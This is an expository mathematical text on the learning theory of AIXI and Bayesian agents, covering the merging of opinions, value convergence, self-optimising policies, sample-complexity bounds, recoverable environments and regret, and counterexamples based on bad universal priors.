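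David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if every event with probability 0 for the learner also has true probability 0, then the total variation distance between the learner's forecasts and the true probabilities goes to zero with true probability one. Game theorists call this the merging of opinions. A mixture ξ that contains μ meets the condition, because dominance extends from histories to all events, so any event with probability 0 under ξ also has probability 0 under μ.

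For such a mixture, we can see why merging happens by following the weight of μ, which after the history h is w(μ | h) = w_μ · μ(h)/ξ(h) by Bayes' rule. When μ generates the percepts, the reciprocal 1/w(μ | h) never rises on average. In the button machine it starts at 1/0.5 = 2. After a press of red in A, it is 1/0.8 with probability 0.8 and 1/0.2 with probability 0.2, so its average is again 2. By martingale theory, such a quantity settles at a finite limit with probability one, so the weight of the true environment settles at a positive value. The weight also has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its initial value. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* uses this type of bound in its proof.

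The total variation distance between μ and ξ after h equals the average, over the futures that μ can produce, of

max( 0, 1 − w(μ | h) / w∞ )

where w∞ is the value at which the weight of μ settles in that future. Any disagreement that remains must show up as a further move in the weight. If the agent always presses red in environment A, the weight of A settles at 1. The distance is then 0.5 at the start, 0.2 after a first press that pays and 0.8 after one that doesn't. If the agent always presses green, the weight of A stays at 0.5 and the distance is 0 from the beginning. In every case the weight settles, so the fraction tends to 1, and a standard convergence theorem carries this over to the average, which tends to 0.

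The agent's predictions can therefore merge with μ without the agent identifying μ. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the limiting weights of all candidates sum to 1. This needs proof for an infinite class because weight might otherwise keep shifting to ever more complicated candidates. They also show that each candidate either merges with μ or loses all its weight in the limit. The agent is left with environments that agree about everything on its own path but may disagree about what would happen elsewhere.

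### The value of one's own policy

The step from merging to values is short. The discounted reward that a policy collects, after normalisation, is a number between 0 and 1. If two processes differ by at most 0.03 on the probability of every event, their averages of such a number differ by at most 0.03. This gives on-policy value convergence. For any policy π and any μ in the class,

V(π, ξ; h) − V(π, μ; h) → 0

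with probability one, when π acts in μ and h is the growing history. Hutter proved in his 2005 book that the difference vanishes in mean. Leike strengthened this to probability one and extended it to other learners. With strong merging, as here, the result holds for every discount function, including those whose horizon grows with age.

One of those other learners, the minimum description length method, picks the single candidate that gives the shortest combined code for the model and the data, instead of averaging over candidates. Its choice may keep changing forever, but the values it computes for the agent's policy still converge. The convergence result is weaker for the speed prior, which penalises programs for their running time as well as their length. Leike's theorem covers only agents with a bounded horizon in environments whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time,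 and it proves only that the running average of the value error goes to zero.

With geometric discounting, the error bound from the start of this section also yields a rate. The divergence between μ and ξ over the next k steps is the expected sum of k one-step terms. Summed over all starting points, each dₜ counts at most k times, so the total is at most k · ln(1/w_μ). Pinsker's inequality says that the squared k-step distance is at most half the divergence. A reward k steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹ in the value, and the average of k under these weights is 1/(1 − γ). Putting the pieces together,

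E[ Σ(t) ( V(π, ξ) − V(π, μ) )² ] ≤ ln(1/w_μ) / ( 2(1 − γ) )

where the sum runs over all steps of the agent's life. For w_μ = 2⁻²⁰ and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 69. The agent therefore misjudges the value of its own policy by more than 0.1 on at most about 6,900 steps in expectation. With γ = 0.99 the limit is ten times as high.

### How AIXI can stay worse than a rival

On-policy convergence holds for any policy, including a terrible one. It becomes informative about AIXI's actions only in combination with the fact that AIXI maximises value in the mixture. Let π be AIXI's policy and let ρ be any rival that could take over after the history h. With all values taken after h, AIXI's shortfall against the rival is

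V(ρ, μ) − V(π, μ) = [ V(ρ, μ) − V(ρ, ξ) ] + [ V(ρ, ξ) − V(π, ξ) ] + [ V(π, ξ) − V(π, μ) ]

This is only arithmetic, since the added terms cancel, but each bracket has a meaning:

- V(ρ, μ) − V(ρ, ξ) is the amount by which the mixture underestimates the rival.
- V(ρ, ξ) − V(π, ξ) is never positive, because no policy has a higher value in ξ than π does. With a time-consistent discount, this remains true after every history that AIXI reaches.
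- V(π, ξ) − V(π, μ) is AIXI's error about its own value, which goes to zero with probability one.

If AIXI's value repeatedly falls at least 0.2 below that of a rival policy, then in the long run the mixture must underestimate the rival's value by nearly 0.2 or more at those same times. If the rival is the optimal policy for μ, the shortfall is the suboptimality gap.

The underestimate has to concern actions that AIXI doesn't take. If the rival acted as AIXI does throughout the effective horizon, it would have nearly the same value as AIXI, and AIXI's error in estimating its own value vanishes. An overestimate can't cause a lasting loss. Suppose AIXI follows a plan because the mixture values it at 0.9 when it is really worth 0.5. As long as AIXI keeps to the plan, the estimate must converge to 0.5, and AIXI switches as soon as the mixture assigns a higher value to another plan. If an agent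 underrates an action and avoids it, its estimate isn't corrected in this way.

In the safe-or-risky example with a trap, the risky action is worth 1 but the mixture values it at 0.2, so the underestimate is 0.8. The planning bracket is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and AIXI's error about itself is 0, so the shortfall is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.5. A dogmatic prior is designed to create the same kind of underestimate by making every departure from one fixed policy seem to bring permanent punishment.

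The underestimate can't be total. A policy's value in the mixture is an average over the candidates, as Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, and μ is one of them. Take the optimal policy for μ, and write V*(h) for its value in μ. Rewards are never negative, so the other candidates can only add to the average, and this policy's value in the mixture is at least w(μ | h) · V*(h). AIXI's value in the mixture is at least as high, and AIXI's true value converges to its value in the mixture. For every ε above 0, then, from some step onwards

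V(π, μ; h) ≥ w(μ | h) · V*(h) − ε

with probability one. Since the weight of μ settles at a positive value, AIXI can't sink towards zero value in an environment where, from its current position, it could always still earn some fixed positive amount.

This floor may be very low. If w_μ is 2⁻²⁰, there is a 99% chance that the weight never falls below a hundredth of that, which guarantees only about one hundred-millionth of the optimal value. The formula cannot be improved in general. In the trap example, suppose the safe action gives a reward of 0.21 instead of 0.5. The risky action has a value of 0.2 under the mixture, so AIXI always takes the safe one and gets barely more than the floor of 0.2, although it could get 1.

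The lower bound is usually higher than the weight of μ alone suggests. Many other candidate environments differ from μ only in details that don't affect rewards, or in what happens far beyond the effective horizon. The optimal policy for μ does about equally well in all of them, so their weights also raise the bound. When AIXI performs poorly, it is because it gives weight to candidates that fit its experience so far but in which the better policy fails.

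None of this arises when actions don't affect what the learner sees. A person who decides each morning whether to take an umbrella sees the weather either way, and can work out afterwards how the other choice would have turned out. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* covers such passive decisions. Suppose one decision-maker knows μ and another uses ξ. If the total loss of the first grows without limit, the ratio of their total losses tends to 1. Leike states a version for prediction errors. With w_μ = 2⁻²⁰, if a predictor that knows μ makes a million errors in expectation, one that uses ξ makes at most about 10,600 more, or 1%.

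AIXI has no comparable theorem for the class of all computable environments. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) called the convergence results for AIXI "much weaker than in the passive case". An agent that presses only the green button learns nothing about the red one, so no theorem about predictions along the agent's path covers what would happen if it pressed the red button.

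### Slow confidence about the distant future

Even on the agent's own path, full agreement can take an extremely long time. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an agent that considers large negative rewards possible, although the true rewards are never negative. The agent should become confident that "all future rewards will be non-negative". Citing Cohen and Hutter, the paper reports that under Solomonoff's prior this confidence can grow more slowly than any computable function.

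This happens because the universal prior gives more weight to environments that change at a step with a short description. For every n, the class contains a candidate that behaves like μ until step n and then gives bad rewards for ever. Its program needs roughly K(n) more bits than the program for μ, where K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n. Until step n it predicts every percept just as μ does, so experience can't lower its weight relative to that of μ. The number 10 to the power 10¹⁰ is enormous but takes very few bits to describe, so the corresponding candidate keeps a noticeable weight for longer than any real agent could run.

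No computable function f that falls to zero can bound the agent's doubt at every step t. For each k, a short program can find the first step at which f is below 4⁻ᵏ. Describing that step takes little more than describing k, about 2 log₂ k bits, so the candidate that turns bad one step later still has a weight of about 1/k² relative to μ, up to a constant factor. For k = 20, f is below one in a trillion, while the actual doubt is around 1/400 times that constant.

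Much stronger bounds hold for doubts about the near future. Ebtekar and Cohen consider the probability that the mixture assigns, at each step, to a negative or missing reward exactly s steps later. They prove that the expected sum of these probabilities over the agent's whole life is at most s · ln(1/w_μ). For s = 66, the effective horizon of the agent with γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.001, and for w_μ = 2⁻²⁰, this bound is about 915. The expected number of steps on which the probability exceeds 0.1 is therefore at most about 9,150. The same bound holds for any other event that never happens in the true environment.

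Because the bound grows with s, it does not apply to statements that cover all time. It also gives no fixed bound for an agent whose horizon lengthens with age, such as one with discount weights 1/t². Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees that such an agent's estimate of its own value converges too, but gives no time by which the estimate will be close.

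## Guarantees for restricted classes of environments

The convergence theorems don't imply that an agent acts well, and no guarantee of good action can cover every environment in AIXI's class. Two very simple environments are enough to prove this.

### Heaven and hell

The two environments are those of the two-door example in the discussion of regret. In one, action 0 at step 1 leads to heaven (reward 1 forever) and action 1 leads to hell (reward 0 forever). In the other, action 0 leads to hell and action 1 leads to heaven.

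Suppose an agent picks action 0 with probability p. Its value is p in one environment and 1 − p in the other, while the best possible value is 1 in both. Its suboptimality gaps at the start are therefore 1 − p and p, which add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Both environments have short programs, and any class as broad as AIXI's contains them.

Hutter, who introduced this example, did not hold it against AIXI, since every other agent fails in the same way. He judged the mistake more leniently, as one wrong decision made with too little information, instead of counting all the rewards lost because of it. An environment is "asymptotically learnable" if the expected share of wrong decisions, judged along the agent's own history, goes to zero. Heaven and hell meet this condition because the agent can make at most one wrong decision there.

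Hutter claimed without proof that AIXI can learn "every problem of relevance" in this sense, though he allowed for strange exceptions. A related conjecture, that AIXI is strongly asymptotically optimal for every computable environment, fails because of the badly chosen priors that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* warns about. The other response is to narrow the class of environments, and guarantees have been proved for some restricted classes.

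### If any policy can learn a class, the Bayes-optimal policy can

A policy, which may depend on the agent's lifetime m, is self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class as m grows. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any self-optimising policy exists for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimising too. The theorem's only other assumption about the environments is the usual one that the true environment belongs to the class and has positive weight.

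The proof is short. Let b be the Bayes-optimal policy and p the self-optimising one, and write g(π, ν) for the gap of a policy π in the environment ν, measured from the first step. Then

w(μ) · g(b, μ) ≤ Σ w(ν) · g(b, ν) ≤ Σ w(ν) · g(p, ν)

where both sums run over the whole class. The left inequality holds because w(μ) · g(b, μ) is one term of the sum and no term is negative. The right one holds because b has the highest weighted average value of all policies, and therefore the lowest weighted average gap.

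We still have to show that the last sum goes to zero, even though p may take longer and longer to learn the more complicated environments in an infinite class. Some finite set of candidates has at least 99.9% of the weight, and the gap of p in each of those goes to zero. The others together contribute at most 0.001. The same argument works for any smaller positive number in place of 0.001.

The gap of the Bayes-optimal policy is at most the average gap of p divided by w(μ), the weight of the true environment. If p has an average gap of 0.001 and w(μ) is 0.1, the Bayes-optimal policy has a gap of at most 0.01. If w(μ) is 2⁻²⁰, the bound is useless unless the average gap of p is below about a millionth.

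Hutter also proved a version for a single agent that discounts future rewards. This version measures gaps from the current history and uses the current weights, so its proof also requires the weight of μ to stay bounded away from zero, which it does with probability one.

Leike describes the discounted theorem as a source of "great confusion". It requires that, at every late step, some policy could come close to the optimum in each candidate environment, starting from the history that the Bayesian agent has actually produced. A policy that learns to act optimally only along its own history doesn't meet this condition. For example, a Bayesian agent that takes over another policy's history of a thousand red-button presses will know the odds, but that history doesn't help a Bayesian agent that has only ever pressed green.

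Leike points out that an agent would have to know μ to tell when it has explored enough for the Bayes-optimal policy to be close to the true optimum, and therefore when to stop exploring and switch to that policy.

The two versions also treat traps differently. The heaven and hell environments have no self-optimising policy for average reward, because the average includes the reward lost through a wrong action at step 1. The discounted version holds trivially, even for an agent in hell, because every policy is optimal from step 2 onwards.

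### Ergodic Markov decision processes

Using the theorem requires finding a self-optimising policy for the class, however crude. Hutter found one for ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states. "Ergodic" here means that at least one policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one, so no state is a trap.

The crude policy takes random actions for the first k steps of a lifetime of m steps and uses them to estimate how likely each action is to lead from each state to each other state. It then follows the policy that would be optimal if these estimates were exact. The random phase lowers the average reward by at most k/m. The estimation error and the resulting loss of reward both shrink like 1/√k. Setting k to about m^(2/3) balances the two losses, making both of order m^(−1/3). With a lifetime of a million steps, the agent explores for 10,000 steps, or 1% of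 its life. With a billion steps, it explores for a million, or 0.1%.

For a finite class, the Bayes-optimal policy also has the rate m^(−1/3), but the constant factor can be very large because random actions must find the path to each state by chance. If there are n states and two actions, and every possible transition has probability at least 1/2, Hutter's argument gives a lower bound of only (1/4)^(n−1) on the probability of reaching a given state within n − 1 steps. This is 1 in 256 for 5 states and about one in a trillion for 21.

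With discounting, the agent's effective horizon must grow without limit. At any step t, the crude policy can explore from scratch for a while and then exploit what it has found. The agent loses little value only if this exploration takes up a small share of the remaining discount weight. With weights of 1/t², 100 steps of exploration starting at step 10,000 use up about 1% of the remaining weight. With γ = 0.9, even 10 steps use up 65%, whenever they start. Hutter's condition is that γₜ₊₁/γₜ tends to 1, which holds for 1/t² and fails for every geometric discount.

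Leike notes that a Bayes-optimal agent with a bounded horizon can fail even in ergodic Markov decision processes, so this isn't just a weakness of the proof. For example, in the safe-or-risky choice without a trap, an agent with γ = 0.9 and a weight of 0.05 on environment A never tries the risky action, even if A is the true environment.

An agent with discount weights of 1/t² and the same 5% weight on A does try the risky action, because any single reward matters less and less to it compared with the rest of the future. Its best plan is to do so at step 37. Hutter believed this was the first purely Bayesian policy, with no horizon fixed in advance, to be self-optimising for ergodic Markov decision processes, and that the result was new even for discount weights as simple as these.

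### Other classes that Hutter proposed

Ergodic Markov decision processes are a small part of AIXI's environment class. Hutter's 2000 paper introducing AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, named several broader classes that might allow guarantees. The table lists most of them, roughly from narrow to broad.

| Class | Condition | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
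| Passive | Actions don't influence the sequence that the agent has to predict | Forecasting the weather |
| Factorisable | The interaction splits into independent episodes | A series of separate chess games |
| Markovian of a fixed order | The next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent steps | A keypad that reacts to the last four digits |
| Uniform | The mixture's error about actions not taken is at most a constant times its error about the action taken | The button machine fails this condition |
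| Farsighted | The best next action settles down as the lifetime grows | Working before every holiday, so that the holiday never comes |
| Asymptotically learnable | The share of wrong decisions goes to zero | Heaven and hell |
| Forgetful | The influence of early steps eventually disappears | Heaven and hell fail this condition |

In a uniform environment, an agent that predicts the results of its own actions well (on-policy) must also predict the results of the alternatives well (off-policy). Assuming uniformity and a bounded horizon, Hutter showed that AIXI's wrong decisions, weighted by the loss they cause, become a vanishing share of the total. The button machine isn't uniform, because pressing green produces no prediction errors while the mixture's prediction for red remains wrong. Hutter conceded that some relevant environments aren't uniform either.

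Farsightedness alone does not guarantee good long-run performance. In the holiday example, working is the best first action for every long lifetime, so the condition holds, but an agent that always works earns nothing.

The 2002 paper adds that some partially observable Markov decision processes, some repeated games and some factorisable environments have self-optimising policies, so the theorem applies to them. Most of the other classes on the list still had to be analysed. In 2009, Hutter still listed the analysis of AIXI in the forgetful, farsighted and uniform classes as an open problem.

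### How many mistakes learning requires

None of these results gives a useful bound on how long learning takes in general environments. Another of Hutter's examples shows why such bounds are so much worse for acting than for predicting. One of N possible actions always gives reward 1, and the others always give 0. An agent can only try them one after another, and in the worst case it tries N − 1 wrong ones first.

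If N = 2²⁰, specifying the right action takes about 20 bits. A passive predictor makes at most 20 wrong guesses in a deterministic environment with weight 2⁻²⁰, but the agent here may make 1,048,575 wrong choices. Its predictions are still accurate, because with equal weights on all candidates it expects each try to fail and is wrong at most once. Each failure rules out only one of about a million candidates, so the agent learns very little from it.

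The number of mistakes can therefore grow in proportion to the number of candidates rather than its logarithm. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) proved in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* that, for any finite class, the number of mistakes need not be much worse than that. An agent's sample complexity is a limit on the number of steps at which its gap exceeds ε, and this limit must hold with probability at least 1 − δ in every environment of the class.

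Their algorithm, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), works by elimination. It starts with N candidate environments and repeats these steps:

1. Among the candidates still in play, it finds the two that disagree most about the discounted reward of some policy over the next d steps, where d is an effective horizon. It considers only policies that are optimal in some candidate.
2. If they disagree by more than ε/4, it follows that policy for d steps and compares the reward it receives with both predictions.
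3. If they disagree by less, it takes the action that is optimal in the first remaining candidate.
4. It eliminates a candidate once that candidate's accumulated prediction error is too large to be bad luck.

Algorithms for Markov decision processes usually count how often each action leads from one state to another. MERL can't do this, because no history ever occurs twice, so it tests predictions of total reward instead. As long as the true environment has not been ruled out, its prediction lies between the highest and lowest predictions, and at least one of those two must be off by more than ε/8. Which one is unknown, and this makes the proof difficult. The true environment's errors average out to zero, so with high probability the tests never rule it out.

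When MERL isn't exploring, each policy under consideration has nearly the same value in all the remaining candidate environments. The policy that is optimal in one of them is therefore nearly optimal in the true environment, where its value is at most 5ε/8 below the optimum.

For values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound on the number of steps with a gap above ε is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

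N / ( ε² (1 − γ) )

Lattimore and colleagues also constructed a class of environments in which no algorithm can do better than this, apart from such factors. The agent has N actions to choose from, and in each environment a different one is slightly better than the rest, so the agent has to test every action many times to find it.

With 100 candidates, ε = 1/8 and γ = 0.9, the expression comes to 64,000. For δ = 0.01, the theorem's explicit bound is far larger, at about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ suboptimal steps. The theorem is therefore much more useful for understanding how the number of mistakes grows than for estimating how many to expect.

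The bound can also be far too pessimistic for classes with more structure. If the class consists of all Markov decision processes with a given number of states, the number of candidates needed to cover it grows exponentially with the number of states. Algorithms designed for that class need a number of steps that grows at most quadratically with the number of states, because an observation about one state is evidence about many candidates at once.

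Infinite classes can also have finite bounds. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in any policy's value between them, after any history. If N balls of radius ε cover the class, a version of MERL that tests whole balls achieves the same bound for gaps above 2ε. For example, a class might contain one environment for each probability, from 0 to 1, that the red button gives a reward. With γ = 0.9, changing this probability by 0.01 changes the value of any policy by at most 0.1, so 50 balls of radius 0.1 cover the class.

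This works for every compact class. A class is compact here if it contains its limits and finitely many balls of any given size cover it. The class of all computable environments isn't compact, and no agent has a single finite bound that holds for every environment in it.

Like asymptotic optimality, sample complexity has the flaw of not counting steps inside a trap as suboptimal. An agent can therefore lower its count of suboptimal steps by entering a trap as soon as possible. MERL doesn't seek out traps to do this, so its count can look poor in classes with traps. Lattimore and colleagues blame the criterion for this, which seems right.

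### Recoverable environments and regret

Regret counts the losses that follow an irreversible mistake. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that an asymptotically optimal agent also has low regret if its environment lets it recover from mistakes.

Let V*(h) be the best possible value in μ after a history h of t − 1 steps. The environment μ is recoverable if

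sup(π) | E*[V*(h)] − E^π[V*(h)] | → 0 as t grows

Here E* is the average over histories under the optimal policy, E^π is the average over histories under π, and the supremum over π gives the worst case. An agent that behaves as badly as possible for t − 1 steps and then switches to the optimal policy must have nearly the same prospects as one that behaved optimally all along. In the heaven-and-hell environment, the difference stays at 1.

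Whether an environment is recoverable also depends on the discount. For example, a machine might give reward 1 at every step, except for the 100 steps after the agent breaks it, when it gives 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has just broken the machine has almost no value left, whether it did so at step 10 or step one million, so the machine is not recoverable for this agent.

This environment is recoverable for an agent with discount weights γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t, whose horizon grows roughly in proportion to √t. The 100 lost steps account for about 39% of the agent's remaining discount weight at step 10,000, 5% at step one million and 0.5% at step 100 million. Leike and colleagues note more generally that a growing horizon makes every finite Markov decision process recoverable if the agent can always get from any state that matters in the long run to any other. This remains true when the agent can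 only partly observe the state.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The true environment is recoverable.
- The agent is asymptotically optimal in mean.
- The discount weights are positive and never increase, and the effective horizon becomes a vanishing fraction of the agent's age.

Under these assumptions, the regret up to step m, divided by m, goes to zero.

The proof compares the agent with whichever policy collects the most reward in the first m steps. At a late step t, the two have reached different situations, but recoverability ensures that the best possible value is on average nearly the same in both. Asymptotic optimality in mean ensures that the agent nearly achieves this value from its own situation. Therefore, from some step t₀ onwards, the other policy's expected discounted future reward exceeds the agent's by less than ε.

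This is still a statement about discounted rewards, and regret isn't discounted. The conditions on the discount make the conversion possible. They imply that

regret up to m ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε)

where H is the effective horizon at step m for the tolerance ε. The first term covers the early steps, about which nothing is known. The last covers the end of the period, where the agent may have given up rewards before m in exchange for larger ones after it. Suppose ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000, with the discount e^(−√t)/√t. At m = one million, H is about 9,200 and the regret is at most about 29,000, or 3% of m. At m = 100 million, the bound is 1.1% of m. A smaller ε, with a later t₀, lowers it further.

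Leike and colleagues also explain what goes wrong without the conditions on the discount. If some steps have zero weight, the agent has no incentive to collect rewards there and may lose them. If the weights rise and fall, it may take its losses at the steps with low weight. If the horizon grows in proportion to the number of steps taken, exploring for a fixed share of the horizon loses a fixed share of all the reward so far. Weights of 1/t² have this last problem, although they satisfy Hutter's condition for ergodic Markov decision processes. The weights e^(−√t)/√t satisfy both Hutter's condition and those of Leike and colleagues.

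Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment can have regret that grows in proportion to time. Suppose it can choose once between a reward of 0.5 for ever and a reward of 1 for ten steps followed by 0 for ever. With γ = 0.9, the second option has a normalised discounted value of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for the first, so the optimal discounted policy takes it. After 1,000 steps, its regret is 490. This loss comes from discounting in an environment where the agent can't undo its choice.

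The theorem turns asymptotic optimality into a guarantee about total reward, but it doesn't produce an asymptotically optimal agent. AIXI may not be asymptotically optimal, but Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for every countable class. It repeatedly draws a candidate environment at random according to the current weights and follows the optimal policy for that environment. The theorem also doesn't give a rate. Because t₀ can be arbitrarily large, an agent could waste its first billion steps and still meet the guarantee.

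### Should guarantees cover only learnable classes?

*On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) calls a class learnable if some algorithm guarantees that regret grows more slowly than time in every environment of the class. By the theorem above, every countable class of recoverable environments is learnable, given a suitable discount. The class of all computable environments is not learnable, because it contains the heaven and hell environments.

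Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, made learnability the starting point of a research programme in *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* (2018). Kosoy's definition uses geometric discounting. A class is learnable if one can choose a policy for each discount factor γ so that, in every environment of the class, the gap measured from the first step goes to zero as γ approaches 1 and the agent becomes more patient. On this view, it makes little sense to ask an agent for guarantees in an unlearnable class, since no agent could meet them. Hutter had suggested something similar in 2009, writing that if no policy can solve a task, AIXI "should not be blamed for failing".

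The inequality behind the self-optimising theorem also shows that if a countable class is learnable in Kosoy's sense, a Bayes-optimal agent that gives every environment in it a positive weight learns it. In the safe-or-risky choice, for example, an agent that gives environment A a weight of 0.05 tries the risky action once γ exceeds about 0.95. If a failed try leads into a trap, the class is unlearnable and raising γ doesn't help. This suggests that many of AIXI's difficulties come more from the breadth of its class than from Bayesian planning.

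The obvious objection is that the real world contains traps. A robot can drive off a cliff, and a company can go bankrupt. A theory that covers only recoverable environments would leave out the situations in which a guarantee matters most. But Leike and colleagues note that for classes without recoverability, an agent in general either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal.

This objection is strong against recoverability but weaker against learnability, because a learnable class can contain traps. Suppose a sign in front of the two doors always shows which one leads to heaven. Hell is still permanent, so neither environment is recoverable, but an agent that follows the sign has no regret. A class is unlearnable when the agent can't find out where the traps are before it has to risk them. Whether a class is learnable therefore depends on what the agent knows at the start as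 well as on the world. Any single environment forms a learnable class by itself, even if it has traps, because the agent can follow the policy that is optimal there.

An agent could get knowledge about traps from outside its own experience, much as people avoid cliffs because they inherit some caution and others warn them. Kosoy doesn't assume that the world is free of traps, and has studied agents that can hand decisions to an adviser who knows how to avoid them. If the adviser is reliable, such an agent can have low regret in some classes of environments that it couldn't learn alone.

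## Counterexamples in which the prior locks in poor behaviour

Hutter conjectured in his 2005 book that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that its average gap from the optimal value would shrink to zero. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, the refutation covers every Bayesian agent with a static prior, which the designer fixes at the start and only Bayes' rule changes afterwards. Orseau returned to the problem in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

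The result was unexpected because researchers usually assume that Bayesian planning handles the trade-off between exploring and exploiting in a principled way. It does in the sense that AIXI explores exactly as much as is worthwhile under its prior, but in some environments that amount is finite.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Leike gives a compact version of Orseau's environment, μ, in which the agent has two actions. Exploiting gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves the agent where it is. Exploring at step t starts a detour of n steps without reward, after which the agent is back at the start. The length n is the effective horizon for a tolerance of 1/t, so later detours are longer. With γ = 0.9, a detour starting at step 1,000 lasts 66 steps, and one starting at step one million lasts 132. The best policy in μ is never to explore, and its value is 1/2.

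Suppose that AIXI explored infinitely often in μ. Whenever it started a detour at step t, its true value would be at most 1/t, because almost all of the remaining discount weight is on steps with zero reward. AIXI's estimate of its own value converges to the true value, so the estimate at these steps would also approach 0.

But this contradicts the lower bound from the convergence theorems, which says that the estimate is at least the weight of μ times the best value in μ. That best value is 1/2 at the start of a detour, and the weight of the deterministic μ never drops below its starting value w, so the estimate stays at or above w/2. Hence there is a step t₀ from which AIXI never explores again.

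A second environment is identical to μ until t₀ and then pays 1 whenever the agent takes the exploring action. It is computable, since a program only has to contain the number t₀. AIXI receives the same percepts in both environments, so it acts the same way in both and never detects the change. From t₀ onwards it gets 1/2 per step when it could get 1. Neither this gap nor its running average goes to zero, so AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal.

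This argument works for any prior that gives every computable environment a positive weight. The prior affects only how late t₀ comes, which may be extremely late. For w = 2⁻²⁰ and γ = 0.9, the earlier bound on squared value errors still allows about 10¹⁵ detours after step four million. The theorem describes eventual behaviour, so we can conclude little from it about any realistic lifetime.

Orseau named this the "good enough effect", because the agent's current strategy eventually becomes good enough that another experiment isn't worth the reward it would give up. The effect appears much earlier in a smaller example. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gives 0 until some unknown step k and 1 from then on. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to the change never coming, 1/4 to k = 1, 1/8 to k = 2 and so on. With γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent tries the risky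 action at step 2 and, if that fails, once more at step 6. If that fails too, it never tries again, because the chance that the change is still to come is then 1 in 65, and a try is only worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 1 in 11. If the change comes at step 7, the agent gets 0.5 less than it could have at every step from then on.

This prior was not chosen to make the agent behave poorly. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* has a similar example, in which a Bayesian agent must explore early but has no reason to explore again once it has done so at step 100 or later. Under the universal prior, the weight on late changes falls much more slowly than in these examples, but it still falls to zero because the weights have a finite sum.

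### A prior under which no action matters

In Orseau's environment, AIXI fails only after it has stopped exploring. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unlucky choice of reference machine can make it behave badly from the first step. They also found that, without further assumptions about the machine, AIXI is not guaranteed to succeed even in easier classes of environment, such as Markov decision processes or sequence prediction.

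The simpler construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps and two possible actions, 0 and 1. The new reference machine treats the first m bits of every program as a mask. If bit t of the mask is 1, the machine flips the agent's action at step t. It then runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine, with the resulting actions as input.

All masks have the same length and therefore the same weight. With m = 2, there are four masks, which turn the actions 0, 1 into 01, 00, 11 and 10. They turn 1, 1 into the same four sequences in a different order. The mixture therefore assigns the same probabilities to the percepts whatever the agent does. Every policy has the same value and is optimal, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

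Experience doesn't help the agent within its lifetime, because the mask bit for the next action is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever has happened so far. With more than two actions, the mask shifts the action around a circle instead of flipping it. The construction needs a machine with no programs of m bits or fewer, and it fails if the lifetime is made longer on the same machine. Leike and Hutter themselves call the construction unnatural.

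### A prior that enforces any policy

The dogmatic prior is more disturbing because it works for infinite lifetimes and needs only a small change to the weights. Choose any computable policy π, however foolish, and any small number ε. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν in two parts:

- As long as the agent does what π would do, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as the original mixture ξ.
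- From the agent's first departure from π, ν pays 0 for ever.

This environment is in AIXI's class, because π is computable and the class contains ξ itself. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

It still gives every environment a positive weight, so it counts as universal. (The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows.)

ν and ξ assign the same probability to every percept while the agent follows π. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor, and their ratio stays at 1 to ε. The normalised weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ, or about 0.91 and 0.09 when ε = 0.1.

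Now compare the two options after some history h. If the agent continues with π, both parts of the mixture agree about what follows, so the new mixture values π at V(π, ξ; h), just as the old one did. If the agent deviates, the ν part is worth 0. The ξ part is worth at most 1, since no value is higher. Deviating is therefore worth at most

ε/(1 + ε) · 1 + 1/(1 + ε) · 0 = ε/(1 + ε)

which is about 0.091 for ε = 0.1. As long as π promises more than 0.1, following it is the only optimal action.

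The agent still learns to predict the results of its own actions, but it never learns what would happen if it departed from π. Seeing another robot press the red button and collect a reward doesn't help, because ν differs from ξ only after the agent itself departs from π, so both gave that percept the same probability.

If a single deviation from the prescribed behaviour led to any positive reward, it would refute ν, and AIXI would plan with ξ from then on. But if that reward were delayed, the zero rewards before it would count as evidence for ν.

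The only remaining protection is that the threat stops deterring the agent when it has little to lose. AIXI may leave π once the policy's expected value drops to 0.1 or below. If the true value of π sinks to 0 and leaving could still earn something, AIXI will eventually leave, because its 9% belief in ξ gives leaving a positive expected value. But AIXI can forever follow a policy that earns 0.11 in a world where it could earn 1, a gap of 0.89. With ε = 0.001, an expected value just above a thousandth of the maximum is enough to keep AIXI on π.

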